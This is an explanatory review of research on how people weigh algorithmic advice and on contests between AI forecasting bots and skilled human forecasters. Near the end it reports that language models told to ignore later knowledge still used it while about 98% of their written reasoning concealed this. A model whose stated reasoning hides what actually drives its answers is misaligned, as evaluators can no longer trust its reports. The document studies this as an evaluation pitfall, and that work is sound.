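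| Task | Participants | Weight when labelled "algorithm" | Weight when labelled as from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess someone's weight from a photo | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

People gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to human advice every time, even on romance. The researchers then asked 119 academics, many of them specialists in judgement, to predict the romance result. On average the academics expected human advice to get 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but it got about 0.11 less.

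Algorithm aversion means preferring human advice to algorithmic advice that is at least as accurate. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments with 2,367 people, in which many rejected a statistical model that predicted better than they did. Some participants used application data to predict how well MBA students had done, and others ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. A model made the same predictions from the same information.

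In four of the experiments, participants were randomly assigned to first see the model's results, their own (or another person's), both, or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would determine their bonus. The model was clearly the better choice, since human error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about the students and nearly twice as large in those about airline passengers.

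People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even though 610 of the 741 people who saw both records across the five experiments had seen the model do better. In the first experiment, confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.63 among those who had seen both records. Confidence in themselves hardly differed between the two groups (2.70 and 2.66). The result is slightly weaker when only the people who saw the model win are counted, because the drop in one of the four experiments is then not statistically significant.

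Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. Its predictions about the students were wrong by about 23 percentile points on average, which may well have disappointed people who had just read that thoughtful analysts had built it. But abandoning it for forecasts that were wrong by about 27 points was a mistake.

The two papers are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent before they saw any results. When they repeated the airline task with 403 people and no information about past accuracy, 88% chose the model over another participant and 66% chose it over themselves. People seem to start with a fair amount of trust in algorithms, lose it quickly when they see a mistake, and prefer their own judgement to a stranger's throughout. An agency whose questions resolve within weeks should therefore worry more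 about aversion than one whose forecasts take ten years to check.

People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, Logg and her co-authors told 671 people where the advice came from. The human advice was one random person's guess, and the algorithm's drew on the guesses of 314 people. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's a weight of 0.24. By the researchers' standard, the right weights were 1 for the algorithm and 0.5 for the person, so participants underused the algorithm's advice by more than the person's.

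### National-security professionals

For their fourth main experiment, Logg and colleagues recruited 70 people who worked in American national security, mostly government employees and contractors, and compared them with 301 members of the public. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photo and answered three forecasting questions. The public again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, even when it supposedly came from people, so they showed a general reluctance to take advice more than an aversion to algorithms.

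The paper adds that this reluctance made the professionals less accurate. When the advice carried the algorithm label, the public did score better than they did. But there were only three forecasts, and the advice was not good:

| Question | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Tesla deliver over 80,000 battery cars in 2016? | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Will a North American or EU government impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016? | 12% | Yes | 0.77 |
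| Will Britain trigger its exit from the EU before July 2017? | 54% | Yes | 0.21 |

The advice averages 0.34, worse than the 0.25 that someone would score by saying 50% every time. The sanctions came on 29 December 2016. If they had come three days later, the advice on that question would have scored 0.01, and the experiment might have given a quite different picture of who benefits from following advice. The finding that professionals discount advice is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on how the events turned out. It is still unclear whether discounting advice makes their forecasts less accurate.

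### Geopolitical forecasters over a season

The most relevant study, *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020), followed unpaid volunteers for about seven months as they answered real forecasting questions. It analysed a 2018 season of SAGE, the hybrid system from IARPA's competition. The volunteers were randomly assigned to see either a chart of past data alone or the chart with an ARIMA model's forecast.

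Nobody had asked these forecasters for an estimate before they saw the machine's, so the researchers couldn't calculate anyone's weight of advice directly. They used the group without the model to estimate what the other group would have believed. If that belief is *x* and the machine's forecast is *m*, they assumed that people who saw the machine would answer

*y* = *αx* + (1 − *α*)*m*,

where 1 − *α* is the weight on the machine. They then found the *α* that best fitted the forecasts on each question in each period. Suppose people without the model average 40% and the machine says 80%. If people with the model average 46%, the weight on the machine is 6/40, or 0.15.

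Forecasters gave the machine's forecasts an average weight of 0.14, so they mostly kept to their own views. Even this small influence made their forecasts more alike, reducing the variance from 0.073 to 0.052. That is about the drop expected if everyone moved 16% of the way towards the same number.

Abeliuk and colleagues also split the forecasters into a better and a worse half, using their accuracy on 126 other questions that had no machine forecast. They then asked whether people gave the machine more weight when it "confirmed" their view, meaning that it leaned further towards the answer they already favoured. If a group says 70%, a machine that says 80% confirms its view and one that says 60% doesn't. On otherwise average questions, the paper's regression gives these weights on the machine:

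| Forecasters | Machine did not confirm their view | Machine confirmed their view |
|---|---|---|
| Better half | 15% | 20% |
| Worse half | 7% | 15% |

The worse half of forecasters gave the machine's forecast twice as much weight when it agreed with them as when it didn't. For the better half, the difference was smaller and only borderline significant. The machine's forecast had the most influence when it was far from the group's forecast in the direction the group already leaned, so it tended to make people more confident in their views more than it changed their minds.

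The better forecasters were also better at judging when to rely on the machine. The researchers measured the machine's helpfulness on a question by the share of unaided forecasters it beat. When helpfulness rose by one standard deviation, the better half of forecasters gave the machine 4.6 percentage points more weight. The worse half gave it 1.5 points more, which is too little to distinguish from no change. Across both halves, forecasters gave the machine somewhat more weight when its past record was better. The paper's regression suggests that people relied on the machine less when a question was hard, but its discussion suggests the opposite.

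The paper acknowledges most of the limits of these estimates. The method can't distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own view, since either could produce a low weight. It estimates weights for groups, so a weight of 14% could mean that everyone moved slightly towards the machine's forecast or that one person in seven copied it. The regression explains only 17% to 18% of the variation in the weights. It also can't show whether recognising a helpful machine makes people more accurate, or whether people who put in more effort do better at both.

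### Why more trust is not the aim

Abeliuk and colleagues simulated what would have happened if the forecasters had given the machine's forecasts more than 14% weight. Their forecasts would have improved on questions where the machine was good and worsened where it was poor, and the losses would have outweighed the gains. The models were simple and often did worse than people, and the researchers conclude that the forecasters were right to rely mainly on themselves. A better sense of when to follow the machine would have helped them.

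Three hypothetical analysts use the same algorithm to forecast exchange rates, where its forecasts should get a weight of 0.8, and coups, where they should get 0.2. The analysts' own forecasts typically differ from the algorithm's by 20 percentage points.

| Analyst | Weight on exchange rates | Weight on coups | Average weight | Loss in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
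| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0036 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0144 |

All three trust the machine equally on average, but C loses four times as much accuracy as B, and A loses none. A survey asking how much they trusted the machine would not reveal these differences. People should rely on the machine as much as its accuracy warrants. Giving it less weight than that is called algorithm aversion, and giving it more is called automation bias, which typically involves accepting the machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong.

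Military history has examples of both too little and too much trust in automated systems. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recounts that when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automatic identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Telling crews to trust their systems after the Vincennes disaster would have made accidents like the Patriot ones more likely.

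### Automation bias in a military task

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then got a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether its source had finished testing and training.

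People changed their answers 23% of the time. After advice from the AI, the estimated rate rose from 20% among people at the bottom of an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. In their view, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and those who know most are more discerning.

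The switching rate alone can't support that interpretation, because it combines changes from wrong answers to right ones, which are good uses of the advice, with changes from right to wrong. A result in the paper's appendix is more informative because it separates the two. Among people who had done badly in practice rounds, about half of these changes were from wrong to right for those who knew little about AI, compared with nearly 70% for those who knew a lot. The experiment did not assign people their knowledge of AI, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

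Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 similar members of the public from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to both errors. The researchers suspect that military education helps, but say they can't prove it. Timing may also explain the difference, because the public had answered by June 2023 and many people became familiar with AI over the next two years. The cadets also all came from one country, unlike the public sample.

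A careful observer can sometimes see that a machine has misidentified an aircraft, because the aircraft is already friendly or hostile. By contrast, an analyst can find reasons to doubt a 30% forecast for a coup, but nothing available that day will show that the forecast should have been 10%.

### What seems to help

The evidence that showing people track records helps is mixed. Dietvorst's participants who saw both records got the model's forecast, their own and the right answer after every case, and still turned away from the model, even though it was more accurate. Seeing errors one at a time may make each one memorable without making it clear which forecaster is better overall. An average score for each might work better, but those experiments didn't test it. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, a general assurance that the AI had undergone "extensive testing and training" raised the switching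 rate by only 1.7 percentage points. Abeliuk and colleagues suggest telling forecasters how well the model is likely to do on the particular question, which fits their finding that people needed help knowing when to rely on the model.

Letting people slightly adjust an algorithm's forecasts is a better-supported way to reduce their aversion to it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three experiments in which people chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's, with money at stake. People were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

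A cap on the adjustment also limits the damage. If analysts can move a forecast by up to 5 percentage points and their changes are unrelated to the machine's errors, they worsen the average Brier score by at most 0.05², or 0.0025. That is a small loss if they would otherwise ignore the machine. But 5 points is too much for rare events. For the embassy that should take precautions above a 2% risk, a change from 1% to 6% reverses the decision.

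Mellers, Lu and McCoy, in *Predicting the future with humans and AI*, similarly expect people to resist a hybrid forecast less than a purely algorithmic one, especially if the algorithm has human-like features. This is a hypothesis. The second part should make an agency uneasy, because human-like features such as a friendly voice would raise trust in a bad model as much as in a good one.

Training could in principle improve people's judgement about when to trust a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and air-defence units, and recommends training along with better design and procedures. SAGE's training course made its users more accurate, but the gain may have come from its general advice on forecasting rather than from any effect on trust.

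Asking analysts to commit to an estimate before they see the machine's lets the agency calculate how much weight each analyst gives the machine and, once enough questions have resolved, how much they should have given it. It's less clear that committing first improves the final forecast. The participants in Logg's advice experiments and in Horowitz and Kahn's all answered first, so there was no comparison group that hadn't. Answering first might keep an analyst from copying the machine, or it might make them defend a bad guess.

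These remedies do not get easier as machines improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Someone who has seen a forecaster do well two hundred times has little reason to check the next forecast carefully.

### Language models

Two studies described earlier suggest that people make both mistakes with language models too. Ming's Automators, and the people who used the deliberately poor chatbot in the trial by Schoenegger and colleagues, seem to have accepted a model's answers too readily, whereas Ming's Validators probably gave a better forecaster too little weight. Neither study measured the weight of advice, and the cadets' "algorithm" in 2025 gave them only a suggested identification. None of these studies therefore shows whether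 people give more or less weight to a chatbot than to an ARIMA line on a chart.

People may respond differently to a language model's forecast than to an ARIMA forecast. An ARIMA forecast is only a number with a range around it, while a language model's forecast comes with reasons and replies to objections. Good reasons should help an analyst notice when the forecast rests on a mistake. But Kahn and colleagues observe that current AI systems tend to fail by producing plausible falsehoods instead of obvious errors, and a well-written argument for the wrong probability may be harder to resist than the number alone.

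### From the laboratory to the office

Participants in these experiments had little to lose. The security professionals could win an iPad in a raffle, the people ranking states could win a dollar, and the cadets earned 0.1% of their course marks for taking part. Analysts may lose a promotion over a bad forecast, and it is hard to say whether that makes them more or less likely to rely on an algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person, which would give an analyst a reason to avoid algorithms. But an analyst who follows the official system can blame it if the forecast is wrong.

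The experiments also removed the best reason to ignore a model, which is having information it lacks. Dietvorst's participants had the same data as the model, so rejecting its forecasts was almost always a mistake. An analyst who has read a secret intercept may be right to ignore the model's forecast, but an outsider who saw only the two forecasts would call this algorithm aversion.

Finally, most of the participants used the algorithm only once, for less than an hour. An analyst may use the same system every day for years, see it fail in a crisis, and hear about colleagues' experiences with it. Abeliuk's volunteers came closest to these conditions, with months of practice on real questions, but they were competing for a place on a leaderboard, and no policymaker was waiting for their forecasts.

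## Tournaments between AI systems and skilled human forecasters

Researchers have also made people and AI systems compete, with both sides forecasting before anybody knows the outcomes. Most of the evidence comes from three contests: FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup, both run by Metaculus, and ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Barbara Mellers advises. The human competitors and the effort they put in differ a great deal between the contests, which is partly why the 2026 reports differ on whether people are ahead of AI systems, level with them or behind them.

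### Professionals against bots

FutureEval includes a seasonal tournament for AI forecasters, which Metaculus calls "bots". In six seasons since mid-2024, professional forecasters known as Pros have answered some of the same questions as the bots. Metaculus picks Pros for their forecasting record on its site and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the season from 7 January to 15 April 2026, which 173 bots entered. Ten Pros answered 99 of the 297 questions that counted, and those 99 were chosen mostly at random. The questions resolved by the end of May and covered topics including Tesla's deliveries, elections and geopolitics.

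The Pros had three days for each question, saw one another's forecasts and could discuss them. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of that period, which could fall in the middle of the night, and couldn't see what the Pros had said. Because the bots forecast so late, they always worked from the latest news. Metaculus scored the forecasts that stood when the question closed.

Metaculus then compared two teams. The Pro team was all ten Pros, and the bot team was the ten bots with the most points on questions the Pros had not answered. This is a good precaution, because picking the bots that did best on the shared questions would have rewarded luck. A team's forecast on a yes/no question was the median of its members' forecasts, and its score against the other team was

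100 × ln(*b*/*p*),

where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave it 70% and the Pros 80%, the bots score −13.4. Zero is a tie.

| Season | Bots' average score against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
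| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast poorly in a 2023 test, and two years later the bots were still far behind the Pros. An average score of −20 is roughly equivalent to giving 65% to outcomes that the Pros gave 80%. By spring 2026 the gap had narrowed to the equivalent of 79% against 80%. Metaculus did not run the comparison in between, so the improvement may have been more gradual than it appears in the table. For the same reason, when Metaculus said in February 2026 that professionals were still ahead, its latest finished match between the teams was from mid-2025.

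*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the newest figures. The Pros' lead shrank to 0.26 points (p = 0.935), but that p-value implies an interval of about six points either way, wider than the one for spring. The summer result is therefore closer to zero but weaker evidence about whether the two teams are equal. Even the spring interval allows for a Pro lead of nearly five points, roughly the difference between forecasts of 80% and 76%.

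In spring the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots had larger margins on the questions they won. Individual Pros did better against the bots than the team result suggests. On a leaderboard that mixed people and bots, Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, when four of them beat every bot.

Metaculus ranks bots by their total score, so a bot loses potential points on every question it misses. FutureSearch's bot answered only 51 of the spring questions and came 41st, although its average score would have put it in the top five. It may have been lucky on those 51. When a team member missed a question, the team's median excluded that member.

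### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench asks many more questions than FutureEval but has tested superforecasters only once. Each round has 500 yes/no questions. A program generates half of them from databases, such as ACLED's records of conflict events or Yahoo Finance's share prices. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute considers these "market questions" the better test of human-like skill because they often call for judgement about one-off events. A machine that can look up many figures has an advantage on the database questions.

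According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, 39 superforecasters made forecasts on 21 July 2024, and their median has been the human standard ever since. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their database questions had resolved. The two types count equally in the overall score, so each of those market questions has about nine times the weight of a database question. AI entrants must answer at least 95% of the questions, and the organisers enter a forecast of 50% for any left unanswered.

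The AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions, two years apart, so the organisers have to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, they subtract the Brier score of the market price from each forecaster's score. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market scored 0.1003, which gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.0173, where lower is better. The leading AI system, from the company Cassi AI, had an adjusted score of −0.0220 on its own questions. Because of this 0.0047 difference, the institute reported that an AI system had ranked above superforecasters on market questions for the first time.

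The broader claim, made in July 2026, was that several systems' overall scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A test can fail to detect a real difference, and 0.14 is a fairly weak basis for calling two forecasters equal. The institute says that its results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that extrapolating from 2024 gets less reliable with time.

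Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they usually revise them and argue in teams. Teams beat individuals in the Good Judgment Project. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complains that the benchmark is unfair to AI because it compares a single model with the median of a crowd. This objection is weaker for Cassi's system, which combines several models.

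Another worry is that the systems copy market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, and Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus calculated the benefit of copying. ForecastBench scores entrants on an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

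| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| Organisers' baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The baseline models, which couldn't search for news, did little better than guessing without market prices. They did much better when given the prices, but still worse than if they had just repeated them. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. Cassi's system scored well above what copying the prices could achieve, and so did the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices.

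After a correction for running 527 tests, however, no entry demonstrably beat the market. Dominus exempts Cassi's system and the superforecasters from the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, but the institute singled out Cassi's system because it topped the same leaderboard, so some of its margin is probably luck.

The comparison also assumes that prediction markets' accuracy stayed constant. If trading bots made the markets more accurate between 2024 and 2026, beating them by a given margin became harder, and the adjustment understates the AI systems' performance. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would temporarily remove this problem.

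### The Metaculus Cup

The Cup ranks people and bots together on about fifty questions over four months, such as who would win Nepal's elections or whether the United States would attack Iran. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and Preseen's system came third. Astral Codex Ten reported in July that Metaculus's forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. A bot won it on 5 September. According to Hindustan Times, other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

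Entrants earn points for being close to the right answer for as long as possible, so the ranking rewards answering every question and updating promptly as well as good judgement. The number of questions answered has a large effect on rank. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that a simple Metaculus bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have placed 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Cup. It would also have placed 33rd, below the middle, among the 54 people who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. The bot would have outscored all of the remaining entrants, more than a thousand people who had answered fewer questions.

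A bot can review fifty questions every morning at little expense. The human entrants were competing for shares of a $5,000 prize, so few had much reason to do the same, and they weren't necessarily the best human forecasters. For a ministry that needs hundreds of forecasts kept up to date, frequent review is worth paying for, whether or not the bot's judgement is better than a person's.

Rankings based on fifty questions also depend a lot on luck. Only two of the people and two of the AI systems in spring's top ten were also in the top ten midway through the summer Cup. One of Preseen's bots had dropped to about 40th. Telling the Future describes the recent tournaments as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

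Stories about trading profits are weaker evidence still. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, which was the sixth-best return in the site's history. With many people trading, a few will make very large returns by chance, and those who lose their stake are rarely interviewed. FutureSearch gained about 6% on $100,000 between June and September, which is probably closer to what a good system earns with a larger stake. Profits can also come from speed. Astral Codex Ten notes that a person may need hours to find and analyse one mispriced bet, while a machine can bet on hundreds of markets a week. The Preseen developer told the blog that he couldn't repeat his result because his system had already taken the easy profits.

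### How the leading systems work

Metaculus's own bots show that a passable AI forecaster can be simple. Each bot searches for news about the question and gives the results to a language model with about thirty lines of instructions, including a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each possible answer. It forecasts five times, and the bot combines the forecasts. Bots like this regularly finished in the top ten until 2026, but the best of them came 18th in that year's spring tournament.

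The systems that overtook them do more research and combine more forecasts. Cassi's system breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for each. It retrieves recent material and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then forecast, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, runs several kinds of search at once and takes screenshots of the web pages that will determine how the question resolves. Another bot, nostreambot, includes xAI's model Grok partly because its errors differ from those of the other models, which makes it more useful to the combined forecast.

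Adding more bots to a team can make its forecasts worse. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for a team of the best ten, because the weak bots added error that taking the median didn't remove.

Some companies also look for information that general-purpose models don't have. Hindustan Times reports that Mantic gives its system specialised, paywalled datasets, and that Preseen is trying to score news pundits on their past predictions to decide which ones to use.

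Developers can also refine an AI system by testing it repeatedly on the same past event. They give the system only the information that was available before the event, record its forecast, change the instructions and run it again. A person who has learned how an election turned out can't forget the result and try a different approach. Repeated testing works only if the system has no information about the outcome.

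Many systems adjust their forecasts after generating them. Metaculus recalibrated the bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 with a standard statistical correction, and their Brier scores on yes/no questions improved by 0.016. That is a big gain for a formula that uses no information about what the questions ask, and it suggests that the bots were systematically overconfident or underconfident.

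It is harder to say which of the other techniques matter. In autumn 2025, Metaculus found that prizewinning bots called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the rest, and it estimated that good scaffolding improved performance as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. But when it tested 33 features of the spring bots, it found no statistically significant link between any of them and performance after correcting for the number of tests. Jeffrey Liang, who won the summer Cup, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, and beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. Most of the bots' skill probably comes from the general-purpose models that anyone can rent.

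Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from a group of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes about ten minutes. If the two are about equally accurate, an agency could buy more than a thousand AI forecasts for the price of one from the group.

### How they fail

Some of the failures are clerical. Telling the Future reports that AI forecasters can't always read web pages that people can. According to Metaculus, one developer lost 80 points on a single question because his bot confused its units, and other bots have mistaken an open question for a settled one and submitted a forecast close to certainty. Bots also misread the fine print that determines what counts as a "Yes".

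A logarithmic score penalizes mistakes like these heavily. Suppose a bot misreads a question and gives 1% to something that happens, when the Pros gave it 50%. It scores 100 × ln(0.01/0.50), or −391. Spread over 99 questions, this lowers the average by about 4 points, three times the gap between the teams in spring 2026. Taking the median of ten bots prevents this unless several make the same mistake. Forbidding extreme forecasts also limits the damage, and 38% of the prizewinners in autumn 2025 did so. But such a limit can make geopolitical forecasts less accurate, since the true risk of a coup next month, for example, may well be below 1%.

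As with SAGE's faulty data, someone with no forecasting talent could catch many of the clerical errors, here by checking the units and reading the resolution rules.

Other failures are errors of judgement that people also make. Telling the Future says that the systems sometimes apply probability incorrectly, are overconfident in their reasoning, and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

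Good Judgment thinks that the AI systems rely too heavily on markets. It cites a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but no better, and its written reasons showed that it had relied on market prices. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was at one point below 90%. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, but this example is weak evidence, because forecasting 100% instead of 90% improves the Brier score by only 0.01 when the event happens and earns the worst possible score when it doesn't.

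### Geopolitical questions

None of the headline results is about geopolitics alone. Metaculus's seventeen question categories include geopolitics, elections and nuclear risks, but its spring analysis breaks down scores by question format rather than topic. The bots trailed the Pros by 2.5 points on yes/no questions and 5.0 on multiple-choice questions, and led by 3.5 on numerical ones. Questions about wars, coups and sanctions are usually yes/no, so this is weak evidence that the Pros still forecast them better. Metaculus warns that the samples are too small to put much weight on these differences.

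An overall tie could easily hide a gap on geopolitical questions. Suppose the bots trailed by 10 points on 20 geopolitical questions and led by 1 point on the other 79. Their average would be about −1.2. An agency that cared only about geopolitics but saw only that average would conclude that bots could replace its analysts, even though the bots were clearly worse at geopolitics. A tie could also hide the reverse, with the bots better at geopolitics and worse on other questions.

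ForecastBench also scores its questions about conflict, which come from ACLED, together with questions about share prices and economic statistics. Good Judgment complains that even the market questions are often unlike the ones decision-makers ask, and cites questions about whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Dominus found that half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which means traders considered them nearly settled.

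Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) may offer a more political comparison. It presents forecasts by experts and the Metaculus community alongside those of Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. The expert forecasts cover only six events, so they will provide little evidence of relative accuracy when the events resolve.

### Whether supervision still adds accuracy

Some forecasters now doubt that people improve the machines' forecasts. Telling the Future wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later its author thought they were close, and that the open question was how much human supervision AI forecasters still need. Several leading superforecasters told Astral Codex Ten that they were no longer confident of beating AI systems. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch told Hürriyet Daily News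 that his colleague Tom Liptay, a superforecaster, knows the machines will surpass him. Most of these people work for or with companies that sell AI forecasts, but they are also unusually well placed to see where a person still helps.

The FutureEval results give them some support. Metaculus says that its Pros use language models, so the contest is closer to a comparison of skilled people who have AI tools with AI systems working without people. In 2026 the people's advantage was too small to detect. But the Pros didn't see the bots' forecasts, so we can't tell from the contest what the Pros would have added by correcting those forecasts. The earlier evidence on combining forecasts suggests that even a slightly weaker forecaster might have improved the result.

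Good Judgment says language models haven't equalled its superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. It argues that people do better in new situations with little data and when a market overreacts. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, traders swung towards expecting the Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. The case illustrates this skill, but Good Judgment chose it, and a fair test would also count the times when the market was right to move.

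Skilled human forecasters have no visible edge over AI systems on at least one subject, the progress of AI itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, says that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated this progress year after year. That summer, they gave a 5% chance to AI solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics in 2026, a forecast the blog lists among the failures. The usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly seems to work badly for both humans and AI systems when the past is a poor guide.

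The claim that people forecast better than AI systems on long-range questions is mostly untested. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, even though his employer sells AI forecasters. But capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check. The Cup's questions last four months at most, and FutureEval's spring questions all resolved within five months. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. This is good evidence of human skill over most of a year, but the study didn't compare people with AI systems.

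## What a track record can and cannot validate

Live tournaments are slow because everyone has to wait for the outcomes. A developer can get results faster by running a backtest, which tests forecasts on past events. A startup could score a thousand such forecasts in an afternoon and present the result to a foreign ministry.

A live record is stronger evidence than a backtest because nobody knew the answers when the system made its forecasts. A backtest is only as reliable as the developer's efforts to keep the answers out of the system. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes many ways the answers can get in, a problem researchers call leakage. A live test also stops a developer from trying many versions of a system on the same questions and reporting only the best, if somebody else stores the forecasts.

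### How the answers leak in

A language model learns from text up to a "knowledge cutoff", and testers often restrict a backtest to events after that date. But the published date is only approximate. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o when Biden met Xi in 2023, and it gave no date, in line with its official cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing the visit in October. The researchers recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events that happened after the model's release.

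That leaves few past events for testing the newest models, so some researchers have told models to ignore whatever they learned after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with nine models on more than 470 resolved Metaculus questions. About 200 had resolved before every model's cutoff, and the rest after. The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on the older questions, and 33% on those about politics and geopolitics, perhaps because large political events get so much coverage. Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the problem, because about 98% of their written explanations made no reference to later events. The models trained to reason at length made the fewest such references but kept the largest advantage.

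Some of that advantage may be legitimate. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, which the researchers attribute to fresher background knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations by comparing two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September, scored 0.204 (lower is better). But DeepSeek had more recent background news as well as possible knowledge of the outcomes. Using either breaks an instruction to ignore everything after 1 January 2023, so the instruction did not make the models ignorant of later events.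 The remaining 52% isn't a clean measure of memorised answers, however, because it may also reflect that background news.

Even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose that, without any such memory, a model would give 40% to an event that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a partial memory of the news moves the forecast halfway to the truth, the forecast becomes 70% and scores 0.09, which removes three quarters of the error. In general, moving a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes 1 − (1 − *w*)² of the error.

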